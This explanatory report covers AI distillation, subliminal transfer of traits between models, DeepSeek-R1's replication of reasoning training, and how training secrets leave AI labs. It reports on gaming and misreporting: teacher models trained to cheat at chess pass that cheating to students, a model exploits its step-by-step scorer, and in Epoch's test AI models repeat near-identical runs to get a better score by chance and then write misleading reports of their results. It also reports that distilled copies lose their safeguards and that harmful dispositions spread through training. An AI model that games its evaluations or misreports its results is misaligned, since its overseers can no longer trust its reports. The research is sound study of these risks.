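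In another experiment, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French to 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never to prompts with men's names. In a third, the teacher had been steered to cheat at chess against an engine it couldn't beat fairly. A student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the model the student started from.

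For the last two results, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, not just on the teacher's text. A fourth experiment, in which the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, shows most clearly how much difference this makes. When a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, its predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, but when a student trained on the text alone, they explained none.

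Teachers can pass on harmful dispositions to students in the same way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 8B Llama models to do harmful work in medicine or sport, such as giving bad advice. They then used these models as teachers to train copies of the original, well-behaved model on harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of the students' later answers that were coherent but harmful. On the same measure, the teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%.

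| How the student learned | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on that text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The on-policy result is the most surprising because the student never trained on anything the teacher wrote. In another test, with a 14B Qwen model, Askin and colleagues filtered harmful answers out of the student's own attempts before each update. The student ended up just as harmful. Inspecting the training text would therefore not have revealed the problem, which came from the teacher's scores.

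A language model's traits can also pass to a student through scores, which carry even less information. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this happens when the model only grades the student's answers in reinforcement learning and writes nothing the student sees. An outside developer might use a closed model as a grader in this way.

A lab that distils its own models is probably more likely to pass on unintended traits than an outsider who copies them. The specialist models that DeepSeek and Xiaomi use as teachers share a starting point with their student, and the student also learns from their output probabilities. If one specialist had learned to cheat on its tests during reinforcement learning, the student could learn to cheat too, even from harmless prompts. No published case shows this happening in a commercial model, and the students in these experiments nearly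 always showed the trait more weakly than their teachers.

### Whether safeguards come along

Distillation may also fail to pass on traits that a lab wants its models to have. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, and warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. It gives no test results to support the warning. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and the article argues for chip export controls, which the company supports.

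The warning is plausible all the same. Claude's safeguards show up mainly as refusals of dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the three companies wanted to copy reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. A developer who sends a million programming tasks gets back hardly any refusals, so the student has few examples of refusing to learn from, like the student that helped with the forged ticket. Subliminal learning is unlikely to pass on the refusals, because the copying company starts from its own base model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies for its statement that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training.

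Askin and colleagues also found evidence on the other side when they ran their experiment in reverse, giving a well-behaved teacher to students that had learned to be harmful. Training on general prompts, with no special safety examples, brought the students' behaviour back close to the original model's, whether they imitated the teacher's text or learned from its probabilities. So safe behaviour can pass through distillation, and in these experiments it passed more completely than harmful behaviour did. But the students had the same base as their teacher and had been through extensive safety training before the researchers made them harmful. The teacher may only have restored behaviour the students had already learned, and a company copying Claude into a new base model can't count on that behaviour being there to restore.

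The most direct evidence about a finished model is a safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions published it in April 2026. They compared Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on dangerous weapons, cybersecurity, political censorship and alignment. Kimi K2.5 had abilities similar to those of the two American models in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

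This is the pattern Anthropic predicted, and Anthropic says Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. But the evaluation can't show that distillation caused the pattern. Moonshot may have done less safety training of its own, in which case Kimi K2.5 would have refused as rarely without any of Claude's text. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of that text, if any, was used to train Kimi K2.5.

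The evidence on censorship suggests that a developer's own choices matter a great deal. NIST, the American standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A model is unlikely to have learned that pattern from an American teacher. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using distillation to give its models a disposition that Claude itself did not have.

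Separating the two explanations would require a controlled experiment. A developer could train two copies of one base model, one on a frontier model's programming answers and the other on equally good answers written by people, then give both the same safety training and compare how often they refuse. If they refused equally often, Kimi's low refusal rate would more likely come from Moonshot's own safety training than from anything lost in copying.

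## Copying answers or rediscovering the method: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

A developer has replicated a frontier model if it gets similar scores on the same tests by carrying out the training method itself. Preferably, some of those tests appeared after training ended. It is harder to establish that the developer's own training produced the scores, because almost every recent model has learned from some text by other companies' models, which is common on the web. The model counts as a replication if the developer would get the same result without that text, and as largely a copy if the scores would fall sharply.

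A developer can replicate a method by following a published paper or, with more difficulty, by working it out alone. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented attempt to work one out alone. OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models were possible, but it had not explained how to train one.

### From Q* to R1

In November 2023, news reports described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. OpenAI published nothing about it until 12 September 2024, when it released o1-preview. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that the model's scores rose both with more training and with more time to think. It did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. It published a few full reasoning traces as examples but hid the rest, showing ChatGPT users only summaries.

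In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck treats Q* as the origin of o1 and counts ten months of secrecy between them. Buck also repeats hearsay that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method.

DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, with its weights and a paper, and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 the same day. R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

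R1's scores were comparable with o1's. On AIME 2024, Guo and colleagues report 79.8 per cent for R1 and 79.2 per cent for the December 2024 version of o1, while Moonshot reported 77.5 per cent for Kimi k1.5. R1 was slightly behind o1 in competitive programming, with a rating of 2,029 against 2,061, and further behind on GPQA Diamond, with 71.5 per cent against 75.7. The 2025 AIME took place after R1's release, so its problems could not have been in the training data. On one of that year's two exams, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0.

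R1 probably also took less computation to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, including its base model, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

### What DeepSeek had to find out

Even knowing that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had many methods to choose from. One promising option was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. OpenAI researchers had written about this approach in 2023. DeepSeek tried it and gave it up because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model in training learned to exploit the scorer.

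Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind R1-Zero, was enough to train a reasoning model. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did not use process reward models or an elaborate search through possible solutions. The two companies published on the same day, so neither could have learned this from the other's paper.

The method needed many problems with checkable answers and a capable base model. DeepSeek assembled roughly 80,000 problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. Its trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed, but models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

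DeepSeek had already published one important component of R1's training, the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the reward an unfinished attempt will eventually earn. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions are also unreliable for reasoning models, which often revise earlier steps partway through an attempt.

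GRPO needs no value model because it scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for attempts at the same question. This score is called the advantage. When rewards are 1 or 0 and a share s of the attempts are correct, a correct attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − s) ÷ s) and a wrong one gets −√(s ÷ (1 − s)). The table shows the advantages for groups of eight attempts.

| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
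|---|---|---|
| 0 | none are correct | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none are wrong |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, so the model can build on an approach it seldom tries. Questions that the model always or never solves have no effect, so a developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Training then raises the average, over all the attempts, of

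min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_i

Here A_i is the advantage of attempt i, and ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so training stops raising an attempt's probability once it has become much more likely. D_i estimates the KL divergence from a reference copy of the model, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from that copy. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model change a great deal over a long run.

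With ε at a common setting of 0.2, training stops reinforcing a useful token that starts at a probability of 1 per cent once it reaches 1.2 per cent, until the model writes new attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 for the model's first round of reinforcement learning, so the same token could rise to 11 per cent. DeepSeek found that lower values could block learning from many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

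GRPO was probably not essential. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a 16B model, PPO did much worse with the default value of one setting but came close once that setting was tuned. GRPO saved computation and tuning, which matters to a company with limited chips.

### Repeating R1 from its paper

The January 2025 paper on R1 gave the GRPO formula, the reward rules and the order of the training stages. It left out the training problems, the batch size and the values of ε and β. DeepSeek supplied many of these details in September, when Nature published the peer-reviewed version. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company added technical clarifications in response to referees' comments.

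Groups that tried to repeat the work before then had to find the missing details themselves. Two of these attempts, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, which DeepSeek had also used to test reinforcement learning alone. Open-Reasoner-Zero came from the Chinese start-up StepFun and Tsinghua University, and DAPO came from ByteDance's Seed division and Tsinghua.

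| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Algorithm | Training steps | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | GRPO | more than 10,000 | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, early 2025 | PPO | about a tenth as many | 48.1 |
| DAPO, March 2025 | modified GRPO | about half as many | 50 |

The DAPO team first tried plain GRPO and reached only 30. The 17-point gap to DeepSeek's result is a rough measure of what DeepSeek's paper had left out. The team got from 30 to 50 mainly through four changes. They raised the upper clipping limit, which let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further, as DeepSeek's unusually large ε had also done. They replaced questions that the model always or never solved, which brought the largest single gain, about 8 points. They gave every token equal weight, because averaging within each attempt had made the tokens of long attempts count for less. Finally, they softened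 the penalty for attempts that ran into the length limit.

Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO with the same setting that DeepSeek had found to work, and dropped the KL penalty altogether. Its success is further evidence that the choice between GRPO and PPO was not decisive. Its low number of steps is less impressive than it looks, because each step used 8,192 attempts, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's run. A tenth as many steps could therefore involve more attempts in total. DAPO's steps were the same size as DeepSeek's, so its lower step count is better evidence that it needed less training.

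Both teams published their code and data. They showed that the method works outside DeepSeek, but because they used a Qwen model, there is some doubt about how much the model learned in training. Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere found that a 7B Qwen mathematics model gained about 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29 from rewards for correct answers. Llama and Olmo models mostly gained little from random rewards. Qwen models had apparently learned much of their mathematical reasoning in pretraining, and almost any reinforcement learning could bring it out. Still, MATH-500 is fairly easy, and the result doesn't show that random rewards could take a model to 50 on AIME.

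The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, from November 2025, can be examined more closely because the institute also released its pretraining data. The 32B reasoning version scored 76.8 on AIME 2024, within a few points of R1. The institute then ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and the score rose to 80.6. That extension alone took about 113,000 GPU hours, more than the 101,000 DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. But Epoch AI points out that Olmo 3's training included distillation, so the model shows that an open group can match R1 at contest mathematics, but not that it could have done so without a teacher model.

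### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

Soon after R1 came out, news reports said that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training it on OpenAI's outputs. But Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice-president of research, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Both could be true, since a company can work out a method itself and still use a competitor's outputs as data.

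DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say the pretraining data for V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add any text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining.

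o1 can't be the source of that text, because V3-Base's data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released. R1-Zero then had no fine-tuning on anyone's answers, so if DeepSeek's account of the training is true, o1's outputs played no part in it.

V3-Base could have learned from GPT-4o's answers, but they could hardly have taught it to reason at R1's level. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer over 64 attempts raised its AIME 2024 score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. On 366 problems from other contests held in 2024, GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent and wrote an average of 711 tokens, while R1 solved 61.8 per cent and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning.

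DeepSeek also tried to exclude o1's text by running about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any of that text was public. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 for Alibaba's own chatbot version, and 18.1 against 4.6 on AIME 2025. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without o1's text. It is weaker evidence about R1, which scored much higher on AIME 2024, at 79.8 per cent, and Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2-Math-7B specially for mathematics.

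R1-Zero is weaker evidence about the finished R1, because R1 also learned from the 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks. DeepSeek's denial to the referees covered only reasoning examples. If GPT-4o's outputs helped R1, they most likely helped with these general tasks, where R1-Zero was weak and R1 was strong.

DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so nobody outside the company can check its account directly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any that a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, the Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the recipe was probably good enough without those examples.

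The NSA, CISA and FBI made a more specific accusation in September 2026. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. It says that DeepSeek had been collecting synthetic data from American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and other models. It also names twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train "their R1 and V3 models".

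DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, so most of the named teachers were released too late to have been used to train the original versions. The table compares their release dates with those of DeepSeek's updates.

| Teacher named in the advisory | Public release | Next R1 or V3 release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
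| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

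The other two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product, but they probably refer to GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025). At least eight of the twelve teachers therefore came out after the original R1.

The list makes more sense if "R1 and V3 models" includes the later updates, but some entries still don't fit well. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before the R1 update, too late to have contributed much to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after mid-2025, so it falls outside the advisory's period.

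The only listed teachers that could have contributed to the original R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. None of these is a reasoning model, and o1 is not on the list. The agencies say in general terms that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the specific skills they name include legal work, creative writing, question answering and acting as an assistant. They list mathematics among the skills Moonshot took, but not among those DeepSeek took. This is consistent with DeepSeek having used American models' outputs for R1's general skills and for later updates. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but what they published gives little reason to think that R1 got its mathematical reasoning from an American model.

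### What it is worth to know that something works

R1 came 14 months after the reports of Q*, but only four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI suggests a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running record, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same, so they work hard on it. OpenAI's announcement gave competitors good reason to use their chips for reinforcement learning, and the few published traces showed them what a successful model's reasoning looked like.

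The timing doesn't prove that the announcement caused the burst of progress. V3-Base was still in preparation when o1-preview came out, and DeepSeek might have tried reinforcement learning on it anyway. The final runs took only about 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero and about another 80 for R1, after earlier experiments on a 30B model. If DeepSeek started only after seeing o1-preview, most of those four months must have gone into finding out what worked and preparing the data and software.

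The reproduction of AlphaFold 2 is a clearer case. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. DeepMind showed its results at a competition at the end of November 2020 and outlined the design, but did not publish the full method until July 2021. By then a small academic team at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Epoch AI puts the gap between the two systems at no more than seven months. Distillation can't explain this, because DeepMind had not yet released the system or its large database of predictions. But the team did have DeepMind's outline, so the case shows the combined value of a demonstration and some hints.

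A demonstration is most useful when outsiders can already do the work. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do such work. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the SDPO paper and could not search the internet.

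Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol had apparently built on older methods it already knew. Both models also repeated almost identical runs to get a better score by chance, then wrote misleading reports of their results.

Knowing the method helped, but it was not enough. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably been trained on text about SDPO. Astra partly rebuilt the method from memory and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, the model fell short of the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

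The test is limited evidence about a company such as DeepSeek, because it covers a single method, and DeepSeek had experienced researchers and used more than 30 times as many GPU hours to train R1-Zero alone. But the DAPO team had a similar experience when its first attempt at GRPO scored 30, even though it already had the formula. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs. They would hardly need to if knowing what had worked elsewhere were enough.

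## How training methods leave a lab: staff, leaks and trade secret law

Employees who change jobs, talk to friends or copy files can spread a training method faster than competitors can rediscover it. A short conversation with one of R1's engineers, for example, could probably have saved the DAPO team much of its effort.

### What there is to take

Some secrets fit in a sentence and others fill a rack of disks.

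| Kind of secret | Example | How it can leave | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | rewarding only answers that a computer can check | a remark at a party | a working recipe |
| Recipe | the order of R1's training stages, with every setting | a document, or a recruit's memory | chips, data and a base model |
| Know-how | noticing early that a long training run is going wrong | several recruits | time to rebuild the rest of the team's experience |
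| Dataset | R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples | copied files | a model to train |
| Weights | the finished R1 | copied files | chips to run the model |

Ideas are the hardest to guard, because nobody has to copy a file to pass one on. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, Amodei said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example, but the sum is easy to believe, since a change that cuts the cost of training by a tenth saves $100 million on a billion-dollar run. DAPO is a small public example of a useful change that takes little code. Its most useful change was to replace the questions that the model always or never solved. Most of the expense goes on finding out which of many plausible changes help.

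Know-how is hard to write down. According to von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), engineers usually can't find the know-how they need in publications because much of it is so specialised. They have to develop it themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask other specialists, and those most likely to have the answer often work for a competitor. In an AI lab, the knowledge is also spread across many people, so an engineer who can rescue a failing training run may not know how colleagues chose the data.

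Security precautions can't stop an employee from remembering an idea, but they can help protect datasets and model weights, which nobody can memorise. A thief has to copy those files, and a company can watch for that. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) advises AI companies to let employees open only the code and data their job requires, and to monitor more closely anyone who is selling shares or interviewing elsewhere. Files can also leak from suppliers, which is why the breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI labs, worried its customers.

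### The dispute over how much secrets matter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding training methods in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to train it. He considered the methods more important at that point because labs would use them to build later, much stronger models.

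Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, or tenfold in two years. Labs had once published nearly everything, but the leading ones had stopped. If they kept their improvements secret, a competitor without them would need far more computing power to keep up. He estimated that this could give American labs an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much computing power, compared with perhaps a threefold rise in China's costs from chip export controls. He also expected models to run out of human-written text to learn from. Progress would then depend on new methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which a competitor might lack altogether.

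Aschenbrenner also thought the labs guarded their secrets very badly. He said that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks, and that researchers talked about them at parties in San Francisco. He thought a Chinese lab could offer any of these people $100 million, and he predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

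Aschenbrenner thought AI labs could keep secrets if they tried. Perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms such as Jane Street protect knowledge that an employee could give away in an hour. But security slows research, and a lab that accepted a 10 per cent slowdown would lose ground to its American competitors, so he wanted the government to intervene.

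Buck takes nearly the opposite view in the May 2026 Redwood Research post, doubting that AI companies have much "secret sauce". Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. If the closed labs had powerful secret methods, the gap ought to be wider. Buck acknowledges that this argument is weakened by open-weight developers' probable heavy reliance on distillation, which means their methods may lag further behind than their models do. A model that learned programming from Claude's answers can score well even if its developer's own methods are mediocre.

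Buck and Aschenbrenner also value secrets differently. Buck judges them by whether they would help someone reduce the risks from AI, and finds that details of architecture and algorithms rarely do. A competitor might pay a fortune for the same details. If Aschenbrenner was right that labs leak, their secrets would soon get out, and a well-connected outsider like Buck would find few left.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long a secret lasts. The table shows how many times more computation a competitor would need to match a model trained with current methods if its own methods were a given number of months out of date. One column uses Aschenbrenner's rate of improvement. The other uses Amodei's estimate, from the same talk, that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls by roughly a factor of four each year.

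| How far the competitor's methods are behind | Extra computation at Aschenbrenner's rate | Extra computation at Amodei's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 24 months | 10 times | 16 times |

A company with money and access to chips can make up for a 2.5-month gap by buying about a third more chips. Aschenbrenner's tenfold advantage requires secrets that last two years and a competitor that finds no improvements of its own in that time. The calculation treats every advance as a saving in compute, which is a serious flaw. A competitor that has never heard of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't make up for that by pretraining a somewhat larger model.

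Aschenbrenner's prediction came partly true, but probably not for the reason he gave. He published it in June 2024 and named reinforcement learning as a likely part of the next breakthrough. DeepSeek released R1 seven months later, and the evidence suggests that it worked out the method by itself. If so, better security at OpenAI would have made little difference, because it could have hidden the details of o1 but not the model's existence, which OpenAI was always going to announce. A leak remains possible. Amodei said he was sure that people were trying to steal the labs' secrets and that "they may be succeeding", but he described no successful theft.

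### How long a secret lasts

Companies in other industries have long had information leak to rivals. For a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield obtained data from 100 American firms on how quickly this happened. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Once it had been developed, they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year. Rivals would therefore often have known about a two-year project before it was finished.

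*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* gives much longer times than Mansfield's because it measures the most common delay before other researchers cite a piece of work. Between firms, this delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after the second firm has done and published its own research, whereas Mansfield's measure stops as soon as the rival has the information. An AI developer trying to catch up is between these two cases, since it has to use the information but doesn't have to publish anything.

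The most direct estimate for AI labs comes from a thought experiment in Buck's post. It compares a job at a frontier AI company, with the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows everything you would otherwise learn n months from now. Buck estimates that the two would be equally useful if n were about 2.5 months, and the median answer from the AI company employees Buck asked was similar. The crystal ball shows what Buck calls semi-public information, which includes rumours as well as published work.

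OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept the early work behind o1 secret for ten months, so an employee then could see much further ahead than 2.5 months. The figure is lower now because, by 2026, competition had pushed companies to release most models soon after finishing them.

For methods, the main example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, named after a DeepMind model. They describe how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, DeepMind published the main finding, that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The finding fits in a sentence, and knowing it would have saved any developer a lot of money. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published. They had either found it through their own research or heard it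 from others, while outsiders were still wasting computation.

Buck also gives an example of a negative result. OpenAI's staff probably knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on long agent tasks would not bring massive gains. Knowledge like this can save a competitor the cost of the failed runs. Distillation can't provide it, since a finished model's outputs don't reveal what its developer tried and abandoned.

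The 2.5-month estimate is for Buck, who constantly talks to researchers at the frontier companies. Some of them occasionally let slip what seem to be important commercial secrets. The estimate would be longer for someone without those contacts. Most engineers in Hangzhou or Beijing probably lack them, although some may have friends of their own in American labs.

Buck also counts only information that helps to make AI go well. The private knowledge he values most concerns how companies train a model's character and handle its misbehaviour. A competitor chasing benchmark scores might ignore this and would care more about data mixtures, which Buck thinks are unimportant. It would still have to turn what it learned into a working model. The figure therefore suggests that information spreads quickly among people close to the American labs, but it doesn't estimate how soon a competitor could use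 it.

Buck does not expect the figure to stay at 2.5 months. It might shrink further while companies are competing closely. If one company pulled well ahead, perhaps because its models had sped up its own research, it would have less reason to release them, and gossip might stop. Two months of research would also produce more progress than it does today.

### What staff take with them

An engineer who leaves OpenAI for a competitor in California can start work immediately, because the state bans noncompete agreements. California Code's *Section 16600* (2024) voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. The ban dates from 1872, according to WSGR's *California Extends Prohibition on Noncompete Agreements* (2024). California strengthened it from January 2024. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that the ban now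 covers agreements signed in other states, that employees can sue over them, and that employers must tell staff such clauses are void.

British law protects employees less, since courts can enforce noncompete clauses they consider reasonable. According to press reports in April 2025, Google DeepMind used such clauses to keep some researchers in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year while still paying them. One researcher's salary is a small expense for a frontier lab, and at the rates of improvement that Aschenbrenner and Amodei give, a year away would leave the researcher with methods that need three or four times as much computation as the latest ones.

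Lists of who has moved between AI labs vary widely, partly because their compilers disagree on whom to count. Court documents give a firmer number for moves from xAI to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin, who heard xAI's case against OpenAI, refers to eight employees who left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time in the summer of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

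It is harder to tell how much such moves help the company that gains the staff. Anthropic's founding is an encouraging example for companies planning to hire. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders were among the first to recognise, while at OpenAI, that simple methods keep improving with more computation and data. They left at the end of 2020. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had a first version of Claude shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but held it back for roughly six months because it was unsure about safety. So a group that left together produced a comparable chatbot in about two years. They brought shared experience as well as ideas, but they also had to raise money, buy computing power and hire the rest of their staff.

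Meta's recruitment in the summer of 2025 comes closer to a test of what hiring alone can do. Meta already had money, chips and a large AI staff, but its models had fallen behind. It recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs, with pay offers as large as those Aschenbrenner had imagined China making. If Meta had lacked only a few secrets, its models should have reached the front soon afterwards, but Claude ranked first in Raschka's comparison more than a year later.

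This counts against the idea that a lab can take the lead by hiring people who know its rivals' secrets. The recruits may still have helped, since Meta might have fallen further behind without them. Meta's rivals also kept improving. Someone who left OpenAI in July 2025 knew its methods as of that month, but the people who stayed kept finding new ones. A fairer test would compare how many months behind Meta was before and after the new staff arrived, and would somehow account for its enormous spending on chips over the same period.

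### Suing over secrets

Even if an AI company can't stop an engineer from leaving, it can sue over trade secrets the engineer takes. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the company has to show that it owned a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without permission when the defendant knew or had reason to know where it came from.

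In the U.S. Code (2021), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. They exclude independent derivation and reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. If DeepSeek worked out o1's method for itself, it was free to use the method, however much OpenAI had spent on it. A company that sues may also have to address whether the defendant could have found the secret lawfully. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, ordered a new trial in a case between two technology companies because the judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove it could have found the secrets lawfully.

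xAI has tested the limits of this law. On 28 August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of breaking a confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking California's computer access law and committing fraud. xAI says that Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. Within days a judge issued a temporary restraining order. A criminal investigation was also under way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), and Li's lawyer worried that complying with parts of the order could incriminate Li.

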